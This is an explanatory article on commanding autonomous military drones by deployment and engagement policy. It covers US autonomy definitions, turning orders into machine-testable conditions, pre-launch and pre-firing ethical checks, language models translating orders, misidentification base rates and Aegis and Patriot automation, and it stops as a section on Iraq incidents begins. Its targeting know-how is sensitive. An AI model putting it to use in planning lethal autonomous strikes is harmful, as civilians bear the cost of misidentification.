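# Commanding autonomous military units by deployment and engagement policy

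## What it means to command autonomous units by policy

Commanding armed autonomous machines by policy means setting standing conditions for how they move and when they may use force, without anyone steering them individually. In the more familiar kind of drone warfare, a pilot flies one armed drone by remote control, watches its video and decides when to fire at a particular vehicle. A commander working by policy might instead order thirty machines to search a named area for two hours and attack only a stated class of target, such as mobile rocket launchers. The commander makes this decision before anyone knows which vehicles, if any, will turn up there.

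An order like this has two parts. The deployment policy sets which units go where, for how long and with what task. The engagement policy sets what they may attack, where, when, with what certainty and with whose approval. "Only rocket launchers" is a very incomplete engagement policy, because it leaves open how sure a machine must be that it has found a launcher and whether anyone must approve the attack.

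Most drone strikes are not yet commanded by policy. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine. But a typical mission still has a pilot for each drone and a commander who decides whether to attack. CSIS also judges that no country has fielded a drone that can handle a whole mission by itself, from planning the route to choosing how to strike, though Russia has come closest.

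### Four levels of human involvement

A person can act on an armed machine at four levels, running from the most involved to the least:

1. Steering. A person flies or drives the machine and fires its weapon.
2. Approving each target. The machine moves and searches by itself and proposes targets, but it attacks nothing until a person agrees.
3. Supervising with a veto. The machine selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it.
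4. Setting conditions in advance. A person writes the conditions and launches the machine, and nobody needs to be watching when it attacks.

The big step is from approval to veto, because it changes what happens when the human does nothing. A distracted operator or a dead radio link prevents an attack if the machine needs approval, but lets the attack go ahead if the operator has only a veto.

One order can combine different levels of human involvement. A commander can let machines attack radar transmitters freely, require approval to attack any vehicle near a road, and have an operator with a stop button watch the whole group. Command by policy can therefore still involve humans. The standing conditions determine how much a human is involved in each kind of case, and someone has to write them before the cases arise.

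### Why armed forces want it

Part of the reason is that piloting drones individually takes many people. By CSIS's count, a single strike with a small piloted drone takes three to six people, and Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. If each drone needs its own pilot, an army that buys ten times as many drones gets far fewer than ten times as many strikes. The United States is nonetheless buying on that scale. The Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group started in late 2025 with $225 million, and its budget request for fiscal year 2027 was about $54 billion. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department also plans a separate Autonomous Warfare Command to bring in cheap drones in large numbers.

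A piloted drone depends on a continuous radio link to its operator, which CSIS calls the tether. Jamming, hills, distance or the curve of the Earth can break the link, and most drones then drift off course or crash. A machine that has its instructions on board can keep operating without the link.

Speed is another consideration. CSIS forecasts that future fighting will produce more data, and demand faster decisions, than human operators can manage. How much speed matters depends on the target. A few seconds usually matter less when attacking a launcher parked under trees than when intercepting an incoming missile.

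These reasons do not all support the same level of delegation. Jamming is a good argument for letting a drone finish an attack on a target that a person has already chosen, but a much weaker one for letting the drone choose the target. The shortage of pilots is a good argument for machines that fly themselves, but one person could still approve the targets of several such machines. The case for setting conditions in advance becomes strong only when there are more proposed targets than people can look at, or no link over which to propose them. Advocates tend to present these arguments as one, so a reader who accepts the first two may think they have also accepted the third.

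### Intent, rules and authority

Officers have long directed people by standing conditions, and most of the vocabulary for commanding autonomous units by policy comes from that practice. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) draws on Australian military doctrine to separate command from control. Command is a commander's responsibility, authority and accountability, together with the work of deciding and leading. Control is a narrower authority over part of what subordinate organisations do, and it concerns carrying out orders.

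Under mission command, leaders state their intent, the outcome they want and how much risk is acceptable, then trust subordinates to decide locally how to achieve that outcome. The approach goes back to the Prussian army, which called it *Auftragstaktik*. NATO has made it its overarching philosophy of command, though armies that profess it practise it in quite different ways. It depends on commander's intent, which Australian doctrine defines as a "clear and concise expression of the operation's purpose, method and end state". A subordinate who knows the purpose can act sensibly when the plan fails and no new orders arrive.

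Hepworth and colleagues think the human role is moving from controlling robots to commanding them. They propose "meaningful human command" as a replacement for meaningful human control, the demand that a human understand and be able to affect each use of force well enough to answer for it. Mission command looks like a ready-made model for commanding machines, but when they ask whether a machine can meet each of its principles, their answer for several is "Yes and No", depending on the context.

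Suppose a lieutenant has orders to destroy rocket launchers so that they stop hitting a town, and finds them in the middle of a crowd of people who have fled that town. The lieutenant knows the purpose of the order and will probably hold fire and report back. A machine whose conditions cover only the class of target, the area and the time will attack, unless someone has added a condition about people nearby. Because current machines don't use the commander's intent to fill gaps in an order, as a human subordinate does, the commander and staff have to find those gaps beforehand.

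Rules of engagement and engagement authority limit what an engagement policy can permit. Rules of engagement are orders from higher authority that state when and how military units may use force. A commander's engagement policy can be stricter than these rules but not looser. Engagement authority is the right to approve an attack, and it is held by a specific level of command. For example, a captain may be able to approve an attack on a tank in open country, while only a general can approve one on a building in a city. An engagement policy can therefore authorize a machine to make only those attacks that the commander who issues the policy has the authority to approve.

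Weapons control status is a standing order that sets how sure a unit must be of a target before it fires. It comes from air defence and has three settings:

- Weapons hold: fire only when under attack or on a formal order.
- Weapons tight: fire only at targets confirmed as hostile.
- Weapons free: fire at any target not positively identified as friendly.

The move from tight to free reverses the burden of proof. Under weapons tight, a lorry that the sensors cannot identify is safe because nobody has confirmed it as hostile. Under weapons free, only the rules of engagement and the law of war can protect it. That may be tolerable in airspace that airliners have left, where most of what remains is military, but it would be reckless on a road, where most unidentified things are civilian. The three settings are still the simplest example of command by policy that armed forces have, because a commander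 can change what every unit under them may shoot at with one word, without looking at a single target.

### The US definitions

The most widely cited definitions of autonomy in weapons are in the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once switched on, can pick targets and attack them "without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version said "a human operator", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *weapons autonomy* page. The removal of "human" matters less than it might seem, because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person.

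An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is a type of autonomous weapon system, though people often assume it is a separate, milder category. It selects and attacks targets without operator input, but is designed to let operators stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, even if the weapon malfunctions.

A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The weapon can still find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has chosen, time the shot and steer itself to the target. Whether a homing missile that locks on only after launch qualifies depends partly on the crew, who must use it in a way that makes it likely that only the chosen target will be in view when its seeker switches on.

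The Department of Defense defines a specific target group as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks or a particular flight of aircraft. A general class of targets does not count, and neither does a specific type, such as one model of tank. An operator who chooses the nine tanks in a particular column has therefore selected the targets, but if the operator specifies only a model of tank, the weapon selects them.

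If the thirty machines are ordered to attack rocket launchers wherever they find them in the area, they are autonomous weapons under the US definition, because "rocket launchers" is a class of targets. They are still autonomous, but operator-supervised, if an operator can watch and stop each attack in time. They are semi-autonomous if each machine has to wait for approval before attacking, or if the order names one particular battery of launchers that a scout has just found. The same hardware could fall into any of these categories. The category matters because most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials and semi-autonomous ones do not.

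The test is harder to apply, however, when targets move. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article in the legal and policy journal Just Security, describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a particular tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. They are nominally still the same group, but unless something has tracked each tank continuously, a drone that finds one behind a barn can recognise only its model, not whether it belonged to the formation. In practice, the drone is then attacking a type of target within an area, which the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon rules out. The article concludes that the present wording leaves it uncertain whether the drones may hunt for the scattered tanks one at a time, and calls on the Pentagon to settle the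 question.

The directive also requires that testing, training and doctrine give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended, and that if it cannot, it will break off or get more input from the operator. For the scattered tanks, a short time limit would help more than any refinement of the word "group", because a sighting becomes less useful with every minute. The directive does not specify how short the limit should be, so the people who write the order must decide.

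It can also be unclear what the definitions apply to. When one commander directs thirty machines, orchestration software often turns one order into tasks for many machines and tracks their progress. If the software assigns the targets and the drones only fly to them, no single drone both selects and engages targets. CSIS argues that the US definition should expressly cover the software that selects targets and directs force, as well as the munition that hits them. This seems right, since the directive leaves room for doubt. It defines an autonomous weapon by function, and a set of drones and the software that commands them together perform that function. But the directive also excludes systems that are not weapon systems, and someone who wanted to keep a targeting program out of its scope could cite that exclusion.

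The definitions may change. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, but no new text appears to be public as of early December 2026, so the 2023 wording remains the one to use.

### "In the loop" and "on the loop"

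Public debate mostly uses the terms "in the loop", for a human who has to act before the weapon attacks, and "on the loop", for a human who watches and can intervene. Just Security roughly matches the first term to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category and the second to its operator-supervised category.

The match is rough partly because the phrases don't specify what the human decides or when. An operator who picks a formation of nine tanks and launches a swarm is in the loop by most accounts, but has not approved an attack on any one tank and may have no link to the swarm when it attacks. A commander who writes an engagement policy has made the most important decision but is outside the loop for every shot. The phrases suit a case where one person attends to a single weapon and a single target.

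Officials also use these terms loosely. In June 2026 a Defense Department official told the Washington news outlet NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that the department ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", and that Directive 3000.09 sets out its position that it has never used autonomous capabilities without a human operator in the loop. The directive instead requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that this phrase is deliberately vague because the right level changes with the setting. The directive also has a category for weapons that need no operator after activation. The official's statement is consistent with that category only if the person who launches a weapon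 and sets its conditions counts as being in the loop. On that reading, all four levels of involvement have a human in the loop, so the phrase no longer distinguishes between them.

Inspecting the machine also doesn't show how much control its operator has. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, and the drone can reportedly complete an entire mission by itself. Yet in a 2023 interview cited by Just Security, the company's chief executive said an operator must make the final decision on each target, which is the approval level. This requirement comes partly from the system's design and partly from the operating procedures. A force that wanted to remove it might need only new software settings and a new order, not new aircraft.

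## How an order becomes an engagement policy a machine can apply

Commanders can tell people what to do without telling them how, a principle that Hepworth and colleagues quote from Australian doctrine as "what not how". An order to a machine has to be much more detailed, because a machine can apply a condition only if someone has turned that condition into a test the machine can run with its sensors, clock, map and radio.

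Suppose the commander of the thirty machines writes: "Destroy the enemy's rocket launchers in the valley this morning. Keep clear of the hospital. Avoid civilian casualties. Ask me before you hit anything near the main road." That would probably be clear enough for an infantry company, but staff officers turning it into an engagement policy would find a gap in every sentence.

### From sentences to tests

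Eight conditions cover most of what this order needs.

| Condition | What the order leaves open | A version a machine can test |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Where the valley ends | The target is inside a boundary on the map |
| Time window | When "this morning" starts and stops | The clock reads between 06:00 and 08:00 |
| Target class | Which vehicles count as launchers | The classifier matches the vehicle to a type on a list |
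| Certainty | How sure is sure enough | The classifier's score is above a threshold |
| Protected places | How far away "clear" is, and what else needs protection | The target is more than a set distance from every place on a list |
| Expected harm | How much risk to civilians is acceptable | The estimated number of civilians hurt is within a limit |
| Approval | What "near" means, and who answers if the commander cannot | For any target within a set distance of the road, an approval from a named officer has arrived |
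| Expiry | How long a sighting or an approval stays good | Neither has passed its end time |

Limits on area and time are the easiest to write, though they still depend on measurement. If jamming leaves a machine's position estimate uncertain by 300 metres, the machine cannot reliably keep to a boundary, so the staff would have to draw the boundary at least 300 metres further in.

The approval condition is easy to get wrong because the commander wrote "ask me" without saying what happens if nobody replies. If the policy treats ten minutes of silence as consent, the commander has only a veto, and may not realise it.

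The time window limits when the machines may attack at all, while expiry limits how long they may rely on a particular fact. An officer may approve an attack on a launcher at 06:10 because the field around it is empty, but by 07:50 a family may be sheltering beside it. *Sensor-Driven Mission Synthesis for UAV/UGV Swarms* (Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi, 2026) describes a design for groups of drones and ground vehicles in which every sensor reading, interpretation and mission has a creation time and a lifespan. The software can combine two readings only while both are still valid and only if their end times are close enough together. It therefore can't combine a radar contact from half an hour ago with a fresh sound recording to identify a target. It releases a mission only when it has both the evidence and an authorisation. Expiry matters even more when a machine loses contact with its commander,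 because nobody can then tell it that the facts have changed.

The commander cannot choose all of these conditions. The rules of engagement may already fix the list of protected places or the level of approval. Doctrine can also forbid a whole armed force to delegate certain functions to AI, as Vestner (2021) notes in *Military Operations and Artificial Intelligence*.

### Every condition must hold

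The policy then becomes one logical statement:

**Force permitted = area AND time AND class AND certainty AND protected places AND harm AND approval AND expiry**

Because "AND" joins the conditions, a single failed condition blocks an attack, however strongly the other seven favour it. For example, a near-certain identification does not make up for a hospital next to the target. Crews of US Navy ships with the Aegis air-defence system use similar stored if-then rules, which they call doctrine statements.

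On a battlefield many conditions will be neither true nor false. The camera sees half a vehicle under a net, or the radio is dead and no approval can arrive. The policy therefore needs a third value, "unknown", and a rule for combining it with the others:

- If any condition is false, force is forbidden.
- If none is false but at least one is unknown, force is still not permitted.
- If all are true, force is permitted.

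A false result and an unknown result have the same effect on the weapon, but the machine should behave differently afterwards. It should move on if the vehicle is a school bus, but if the vehicle may be a launcher under a net, it can look from another angle or send a picture to an operator.

The rule about unknowns can fail even when everyone follows it, because a badly worded condition can turn "unknown" into "true". Under weapons free, a unit may fire at anything "not positively identified as friendly". An unidentified lorry meets that condition, so the rule about unknowns never applies.

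A similar problem arises with protected places. If a map search finds no hospital within 500 metres, there may be none, or the map may predate a field hospital that opened last week. Software that records "no hospital found" as "no hospital" treats missing information as permission to use force. A more careful policy would permit force only in recently surveyed places and treat everywhere else as unknown.

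### Checking an order before launch

Staff who write dozens of conditions will make mistakes, and it is better to find them before launch. The Ethical Control project at the Naval Postgraduate School, a US Navy university in California, is one of the most detailed public attempts to do that. Brutzman, Blais and Wu developed its method with funding from the weapons maker Raytheon and describe it in *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (2020). They wanted commanders to be confident that machines will follow orders and not do anything forbidden.

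The project grew out of work on robot submarines. In the mid-1990s the school tested one called Phoenix, whose top layer of software was meant to replace a submarine's commander by reasoning from general rules. It worked well at sea, but the researchers realized that they could not, in general, prove such a program correct for a given mission. Its successor, Aries, used a much simpler scheme with a fixed set of steps and fixed routes between them, so the researchers could go through every possible outcome and prove that the missions did what they intended. They gave up some flexibility so that they could check an order completely, and researchers made the same tradeoff in the later work on armed machines.

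Analysts first draw a diagram that divides the mission into phases, such as launch, search, track and return. Each phase can end only in success, failure or an exception. Success leads to the next phase, and failure leads to a recovery step. An exception, such as a breach of an ethical constraint, can lead to a phase in which the machine holds and waits for instructions. The researchers added exceptions in the early 2010s, when they saw that more powerful robots would need ethical limits in their control software.

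The analysts next write the mission in the Autonomous Vehicle Command Language, a structured format that both people and programs can read. Ordinary software can check this text for missing fields and impossible values. This catches typing errors, but not contradictions between parts of an order.

Another program converts the order into the terms of the Mission Execution Ontology. In computing, an ontology is a formal vocabulary of the kinds of thing in a field and the relations they can have. This one covers missions, goals, intended outcomes, constraints, end conditions, vehicles and the features a vehicle needs. The order becomes a long list of three-part statements, each linking two things by a relation, such as a goal and the goal that follows it. Reasoning software can then infer what the statements imply and check for contradictions. The staff can enter rules of engagement as constraints,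 such as safe zones and periods when force is permitted, or as authorities they set in advance.

Finally, the analysts run the mission in a simulator, fix what goes wrong and repeat. A commander should then be able to read the result, understand it and approve it. If the commander can't follow the order, Brutzman and colleagues take that as a sign that the order itself is badly defined.

With three outcomes per phase, it is practical to check every combination of outcomes in a mission. The project's simplest mission, the rescue of a sailor who has fallen overboard, had eight phases in one simulated version. If each phase happens once, there are at most 3⁸, or 6,561, combinations, which a computer can check in moments. Loops make this harder, because a mission that can return to an earlier phase may never end. Every loop therefore needs a stopping condition, such as a deadline, low power or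 a human override. In 2020 Brutzman and colleagues still listed the exact wording of these conditions in their command language as future work.

In their hardest test mission, an enemy makes a hospital ship appear to emit a warship's electronic signals, hoping to provoke an attack on it. The researchers wrote two versions of the defender's mission. In the first, machines that detect a threatening signal attack its source at once, so they attack the hospital ship, which the project calls a war crime. The second adds a step that cross-checks the ship's identity, and a human must confirm the result and authorise lethal force. No authorisation arrives, so the machines hold fire, report the signal and start looking for whoever is responsible for it.

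The missing approval finally blocks the attack, and a consistency check would not have supplied it. An order such as "Attack whatever gives off this signal" can be clear, complete in form and free of contradictions, and still be terrible.

The project's published checks do not close that gap. The web page for the Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems* lists queries that set out each mission's goals and branches, find its starting point and identify goals that lead back to themselves. It leaves checking that the necessary ethical constraints are present to "future queries". The latest dated briefing on the page is from March 2022. Brutzman and colleagues also left field trials to later work, so the evidence for the method comes from logic and simulation.

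Running through all 6,561 combinations has a similar limit. It shows what the mission does if the identification phase reports success, but not how often that phase will report success for the wrong ship.

### A second check before firing

In the late 2000s, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and colleagues used US Army research money to build an "ethical governor", named after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out. The governor tests every proposed attack just before it would happen, whereas the Ethical Control project tests an order once, before launch.

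The machine applies prohibitions from the law of war and the rules of engagement, and obligations from the orders for the mission. An attack can go ahead only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does. The rules that encode the law of war sit in a long-term store, which nobody can change without special two-key permission. Rules for a single mission sit in a short-term store.

If a proposed attack passes, the governor estimates the harm to people and buildings and searches for the least harmful way to attack. If every option would break a prohibition or do too much harm for the value of the target, the governor blocks the attack and reports the reason.

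Arkin's group showed this in simulation. In one scenario, a drone detects enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocks the attack because a cemetery counts as cultural property. In another, the target is a convoy between a hospital and a block of flats, with a taxi parked nearby. The governor finds and permits an attack that spares both buildings but might kill anyone in the taxi, because the settings for that mission allow limited civilian harm.

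As the taxi case shows, the ethical judgments in this system come from the researchers, who filled in a table of how much harm was acceptable at each of five levels of military importance. They said the values were hypothetical. The governor applies the table consistently, but a different table would have spared the taxi. The researchers also stated as a major assumption that machines will be able to tell targets from non-targets accurately and report how certain they are. If the sensors miss the hospital, the rule against hitting hospitals will probably never apply, because the system checks for evidence that a prohibition holds and may not detect that evidence is missing.

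It is unclear what became of the idea. Arkin did not know whether the Department of Defense meant to use his project. He told the science writer Hyman, for the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, that researchers get "little or no feedback" after handing in a finished project.

A force could use both checks, since they catch different problems. A check before launch can find a contradiction while there is still time to ask the commander about it, but only a check at the moment of attack can take account of a funeral that began after launch. Both depend on someone having written the right conditions.

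### Using a language model to translate orders

Few commanders will want to write in a formal command language, but a language model could translate their orders into one. Most recent designs use the model for that and little else. *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models* (Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues, 2026) tests one such design for unarmed tasks. A speech recogniser transcribes the operator's speech, and a small language model turns the text into an action from a list of 13, an addressee such as "drone two" or "team red", any further details and a confidence score. Conventional planning software then takes over. If the model can't match the words to an action, it returns "unknown" and the system asks the operator. The system also asks for confirmation when the confidence score is middling, and it does so for critical commands, such as aborting the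 mission, whatever the score.

With help correcting misheard words, the system got both the action and the addressee right in about 70 percent of cases in clean audio and 63 percent in noise. Without that help, the figures were 51 and 42 percent. Many of the errors were simple mishearings, such as "too" for "two" or "read" for "red". The test was hard in some ways, because the speech was synthetic and sometimes barely intelligible, and the researchers deliberately left out the addressee in 15 percent of commands. A larger model would probably interpret the words better, and a typed order would avoid mishearing. These results are therefore a reason for caution about voice control in noisy places, but much weaker evidence about whether the best current models could translate a written order.

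The system also confused "abort", which ends the mission and makes the drone return or land, with "suspend", which makes it hover and wait. This can happen with written orders too, because a phrase like "stop what you are doing" could mean either. Both commands are valid, so a check for invalid commands won't catch the mistake.

The usual safeguards can miss an order that has been translated into a valid but wrong setting. *CommandSwarm* (2026), a system for controlling groups of robots in simulation and the laboratory, passes each order through several filters. A classifier rejects unsafe requests, the model may use only approved actions, and a parser rejects anything malformed or not on the list. Its principle that "deterministic safety gates must decide what is executable" is sound, but such gates can reject only what their designers have ruled out. Weapons tight and weapons free are both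 legitimate settings, so if a model wrote one in place of the other, the file would still be valid.

Models can also fill gaps in an order with plausible guesses. If the commander says "this morning", a model might write 06:00 to 12:00, and nobody would notice that the commander never chose those times. A safer translator would leave the field blank, and the missing value would stop the launch. It would also help to have conventional software, not the same model, turn the finished policy back into plain language so that the commander can read what the machines will apply.

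Krishnan and Ting (2026), in *Drone-Megaddon 2026*, propose splitting the work further, though they have not tested the result. One model would turn the operator's words into a short list of commands, another would search the video for the object the operator means, and a planner would place the drones. If the operator said "follow the red sedan" and a drone followed the wrong car, people could see which stage had failed, which they could not do if one model did everything.

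In these designs, the model finishes its work before the machines act. In *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026), by contrast, a language model keeps planning throughout the mission, using new sensor readings, within limits that other software enforces. That could make drones much better at coping with surprises. But if the drones were armed, the commander would have approved only the limits, because the plan would not exist until later, so the limits would have to cover everything that matters to the commander.

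### What resists encoding

Place, time and object class suit an engagement policy for a machine because people can measure them, agree on the answer and test how often the machine gets it right. This is much harder to do for hostile intent, surrender and proportionality.

Hostile intent depends on what someone is about to do, and an enemy has good reason to disguise it. Brutzman and colleagues cite the attack on the destroyer USS Cole in Yemen in October 2000, when al-Qaeda bombers approached in a harmless-looking small boat full of explosives. The hospital ship, by contrast, looked hostile but was not. If machines judged by appearance, a rule strict enough to stop the bombers' boat might well lead them to sink the hospital ship. For this reason, the project's mission against pirates leaves the order to use lethal force with a person and requires the machines to give warnings first, since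 a boat's response to a warning is better evidence of intent than its appearance.

The law of war protects people who surrender, but they can do so in many ways. A crew might wave a shirt, walk away from their launcher with their hands up, or stop and switch everything off. A current image recognition model might well recognise the common signs, but it is hard to measure how often it would miss one, because real recordings of people surrendering to drones are rare, the signs vary, and some people will fake them. Arkin's algorithm has a branch that instructs friendly forces to take a prisoner if a target has surrendered or is wounded, but it only works if something has already detected the surrender.

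Proportionality is harder still, because better sensors would not settle it. The law forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Even a machine that could count every civilian would need a value for the advantage, and that value changes. Destroying a launcher that is about to fire on a town gives a far greater advantage than destroying one with a broken axle. A fixed limit on expected harm is easier to test, and a limit of zero avoids much of the problem but rules out some attacks that the law would allow. For any higher limit, someone has to decide what the target is worth, as Arkin's group did when they filled in their table.

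These three cases suggest that tactical decisions can depend on values. Whether to fire at a launcher beside a parked taxi, for example, is a clearly tactical decision, and it is plainly also a decision about values. Vestner reports a contrary argument that tactical uses of AI generally involve decisions by rule, while decisions at higher levels of war often depend on values.

### Making the judgment in advance

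One answer is to have a person make these judgments before launch, for a situation narrow enough that the judgments will still be right when the machine attacks. *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (Wood, 2026) defends a version of this view. Critics hold that a weapon is outside meaningful human control unless someone takes part in its decisions or at least supervises them. Wood replies that this amounts to a ban, because it rules out every fully autonomous use by definition. In Wood's view, people can also exercise control by limiting where and how a system operates and what it may target, and by tying each deployment to a particular human decision, so that the system carries out their will rather than replacing it.

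Wood's example is an office thermostat. Its owner sets it in the morning and may be unable to change it later, but it is still under the owner's control. If a colleague with a medical condition visits and the room is too cold, the owner is at fault for forgetting about the colleague, but has not lost control of the thermostat.

The argument is strongest when the area is nearly empty and the time is short. Before sending machines against warships in a patch of open sea for twenty minutes, a commander can check that no other ship can reach it in that time. That check largely settles the question of civilian harm, because if no civilians can be there, nobody needs to weigh proportionality for each target.

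The main objection is that the commander often can't know what the thermostat's owner could have known. The owner could have remembered the visit, but a commander who launches at 06:00 may have no way to learn that refugees will come down the road at 07:15. Wood may still be right about who is responsible, which is a separate legal question, but that does little to help the refugees, who need a person or a machine to notice them.

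The share of attacks that hit civilian vehicles depends heavily on how many are in the area, so the commander's assumption about that number matters even when the classifier and policy stay the same. Suppose the area holds 10 military vehicles and 190 civilian ones. The classifier detects 90 percent of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 1 percent of the civilian ones, and the machines attack everything it flags. On average they attack 9 military vehicles and 1.9 civilian ones, so about 17 percent of the attacks are wrong. If there are 1,900 civilian vehicles instead, they attack an average of 9 military vehicles and 19 civilian ones, so about 68 percent of the attacks are wrong.

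In general, with *M* military and *C* civilian vehicles, a detection rate *d* and a false-flag rate *f*:

**Share of attacks that are wrong = fC / (fC + dM)**

The classifier's makers can measure *d* and *f* before launch, at least for conditions like those in their tests. The commander has to estimate *C* and *M* from what is known about the area. A commander who will accept at most one wrong attack in ten must be confident that there are no more than 100 civilian vehicles, which is hard to know about a valley with a main road through it.

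The certainty condition does not solve this. Even if the classifier is 99 percent accurate on civilian vehicles, a flagged vehicle is only 83 percent likely to be military in the quieter valley and 32 percent likely in the busier one. A stricter threshold that cut false flags to 0.1 percent of civilian vehicles might also miss four in ten military vehicles, and about 24 percent of attacks in the busier valley would still be wrong. A cap on the number of attacks limits the total harm but does not change the proportion of attacks that are wrong. At the original threshold, about seven of every ten attacks in the busier valley would hit civilians.

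Time matters as much as area, because traffic moves. If 95 civilian vehicles an hour drive through the valley, a two-hour window exposes 190 of them to the classifier and a twenty-hour window exposes 1,900. If the military vehicles stayed where they were, leaving the same policy in force overnight, for twenty hours instead of two, would raise the share of wrong attacks from 17 to 68 percent. This supports Wood's case for setting tight limits in advance. But the tighter the limits, the more commanders have to know already, and they want machines to search partly because they don't know where the launchers are.

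A commander can make the assumption about traffic part of the policy. Counting vehicles is much easier than identifying them, so the policy could have the machines suspend all attacks and request new orders once they have seen more than, say, 250 vehicles of any kind. Traffic of 1,900 civilian vehicles would exceed that limit, but 190 would not. However, a count would not reveal that the military vehicles had left. If all 10 left before the machines arrived, the valley would hold 190 vehicles instead of 200, a difference too small to raise suspicion. The machines would still make about two attacks on average, all on civilian vehicles. The best protection against that is a recent sighting of the launchers, with an expiry time short enough that they are probably still there.

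## What automatic air defence has shown

Since the 1980s, armed forces have had air defences that can fire under preset conditions, because missiles can arrive too fast or in numbers too large for people to handle. By 2015 at least 30 countries had such systems. Two American systems, Aegis and Patriot, have unusually well-documented histories. Aegis protects Navy ships, and the Army uses Patriot to protect places on land. According to *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a paper for the US Naval War College, the Pentagon looked into developing them together in the late 1960s. It decided against a common system, and the two services came to use similar machines in very different ways.

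### How an Aegis crew writes its rules

The Aegis radar follows each object it detects as a "track". The crew enters its doctrine statements, the if-then rules mentioned earlier, into the ship's command computer. Montgomery lists the features of a track that a statement can test:

- position and altitude
- course, speed and closest point of approach
- whether the object is in the air, on the surface or underwater
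- identity
- response to an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically

One rule might have the system engage any air track that approaches the ship fast and low and does not answer the IFF query. Another might use the same conditions but only have the system label the track as hostile or alert an operator.

Aegis has four settings for engagements, and Patriot has two main modes.

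| Setting | What a person must do | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis Manual | Work through the whole engagement and fire | No launch |
| Aegis Semi-Auto | Make the final decision, after the computer has worked out part of the shot | No launch |
| Aegis Auto SM | Take one positive action before firing, after the computer has done more of the work | No launch |
| Aegis Auto-Special | Nothing, but a person can stop the engagement | The ship fires |
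| Patriot semi-automatic | Authorise the engagement | No launch |
| Patriot automatic | Nothing, but a person can stop the engagement | The battery fires |

Auto-Special is the only Aegis setting that lets the ship fire without a further human decision, even though other settings, such as Auto SM, also have "Auto" in their names. A crew can use different settings for different threats, such as Auto-Special for cruise missiles and Auto SM for aircraft, which usually leave more time to think.

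*Army of None* (Scharre, 2018) describes how crews prepare these rules. Months before a deployment, a board of the ship's officers and senior enlisted sailors drafts rules for the threats they expect, and the captain approves them. When the ship arrives, the crew runs the rules with the weapons disabled to see whether local traffic would trigger them. The crew also groups rules into packages. One package might be for an attack too large for the ten or twelve people on watch to handle, and the crew can activate it with a single button.

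Only the captain may activate doctrine statements. The captain can delegate that authority to the tactical action officer, who runs the fight from the ship's combat centre, but must do so in writing. A physical safeguard, the Fire Inhibit Switch, also prevents voltage from reaching the launchers unless someone inserts a key and turns it.

Scharre watched a crew demonstrate the settings in a simulator. A manual shot took less than a minute, and Semi-Auto cut that time by more than half. In Auto-Special, the missiles launched within a few seconds, but only after the tactical action officer had turned the key. The officer turned it back as soon as they had launched. In a final run, the crew destroyed their own missile in flight.

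Crews rarely need automatic fire. Captain Galluch, who had commanded the destroyer USS Ramage, told Scharre of sailing in the Gulf for months at a time with no doctrine active. Montgomery reports that the Navy deliberately puts a human break before every engagement. Decades of Aegis operations are therefore good evidence that crews can write, test and store conditions safely, but much weaker evidence about what happens when ships fire on those conditions alone.

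Montgomery thinks this caution is becoming dangerous. The paper opens with a fictional attack in which supersonic missiles hit a destroyer less than five seconds after the crew sounds the alarm, while the ship's key is in the off position. A key that prevents accidental launches can also stop a ship from firing in time. Montgomery's interviews with Aegis operators suggest that they hold back because they don't fully understand how doctrine statements interact, and because they know that weather and coastlines can make a radar show objects that do not exist.

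### Patriot's all-or-nothing automation

An Aegis captain chooses the conditions for automatic fire, but in 2003 Patriot crews could only switch between modes whose rules other people had written years earlier. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot, calls its automatic feature "mostly an all-or-none operating mode".

One of the manufacturer's engineers told Hawley that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system from the early 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where there are many more aircraft to confuse with missiles. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode. But crews used it in the 1991 Gulf War against Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles, which left too little time for step-by-step human control. Hawley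 thinks the apparent success made the Army complacent. It came to rely on automatic mode while assigning less experienced people to crews and training them less.

### Three incidents in Iraq

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries were used to stop ballistic missiles. They were not generally assigned to shoot down aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

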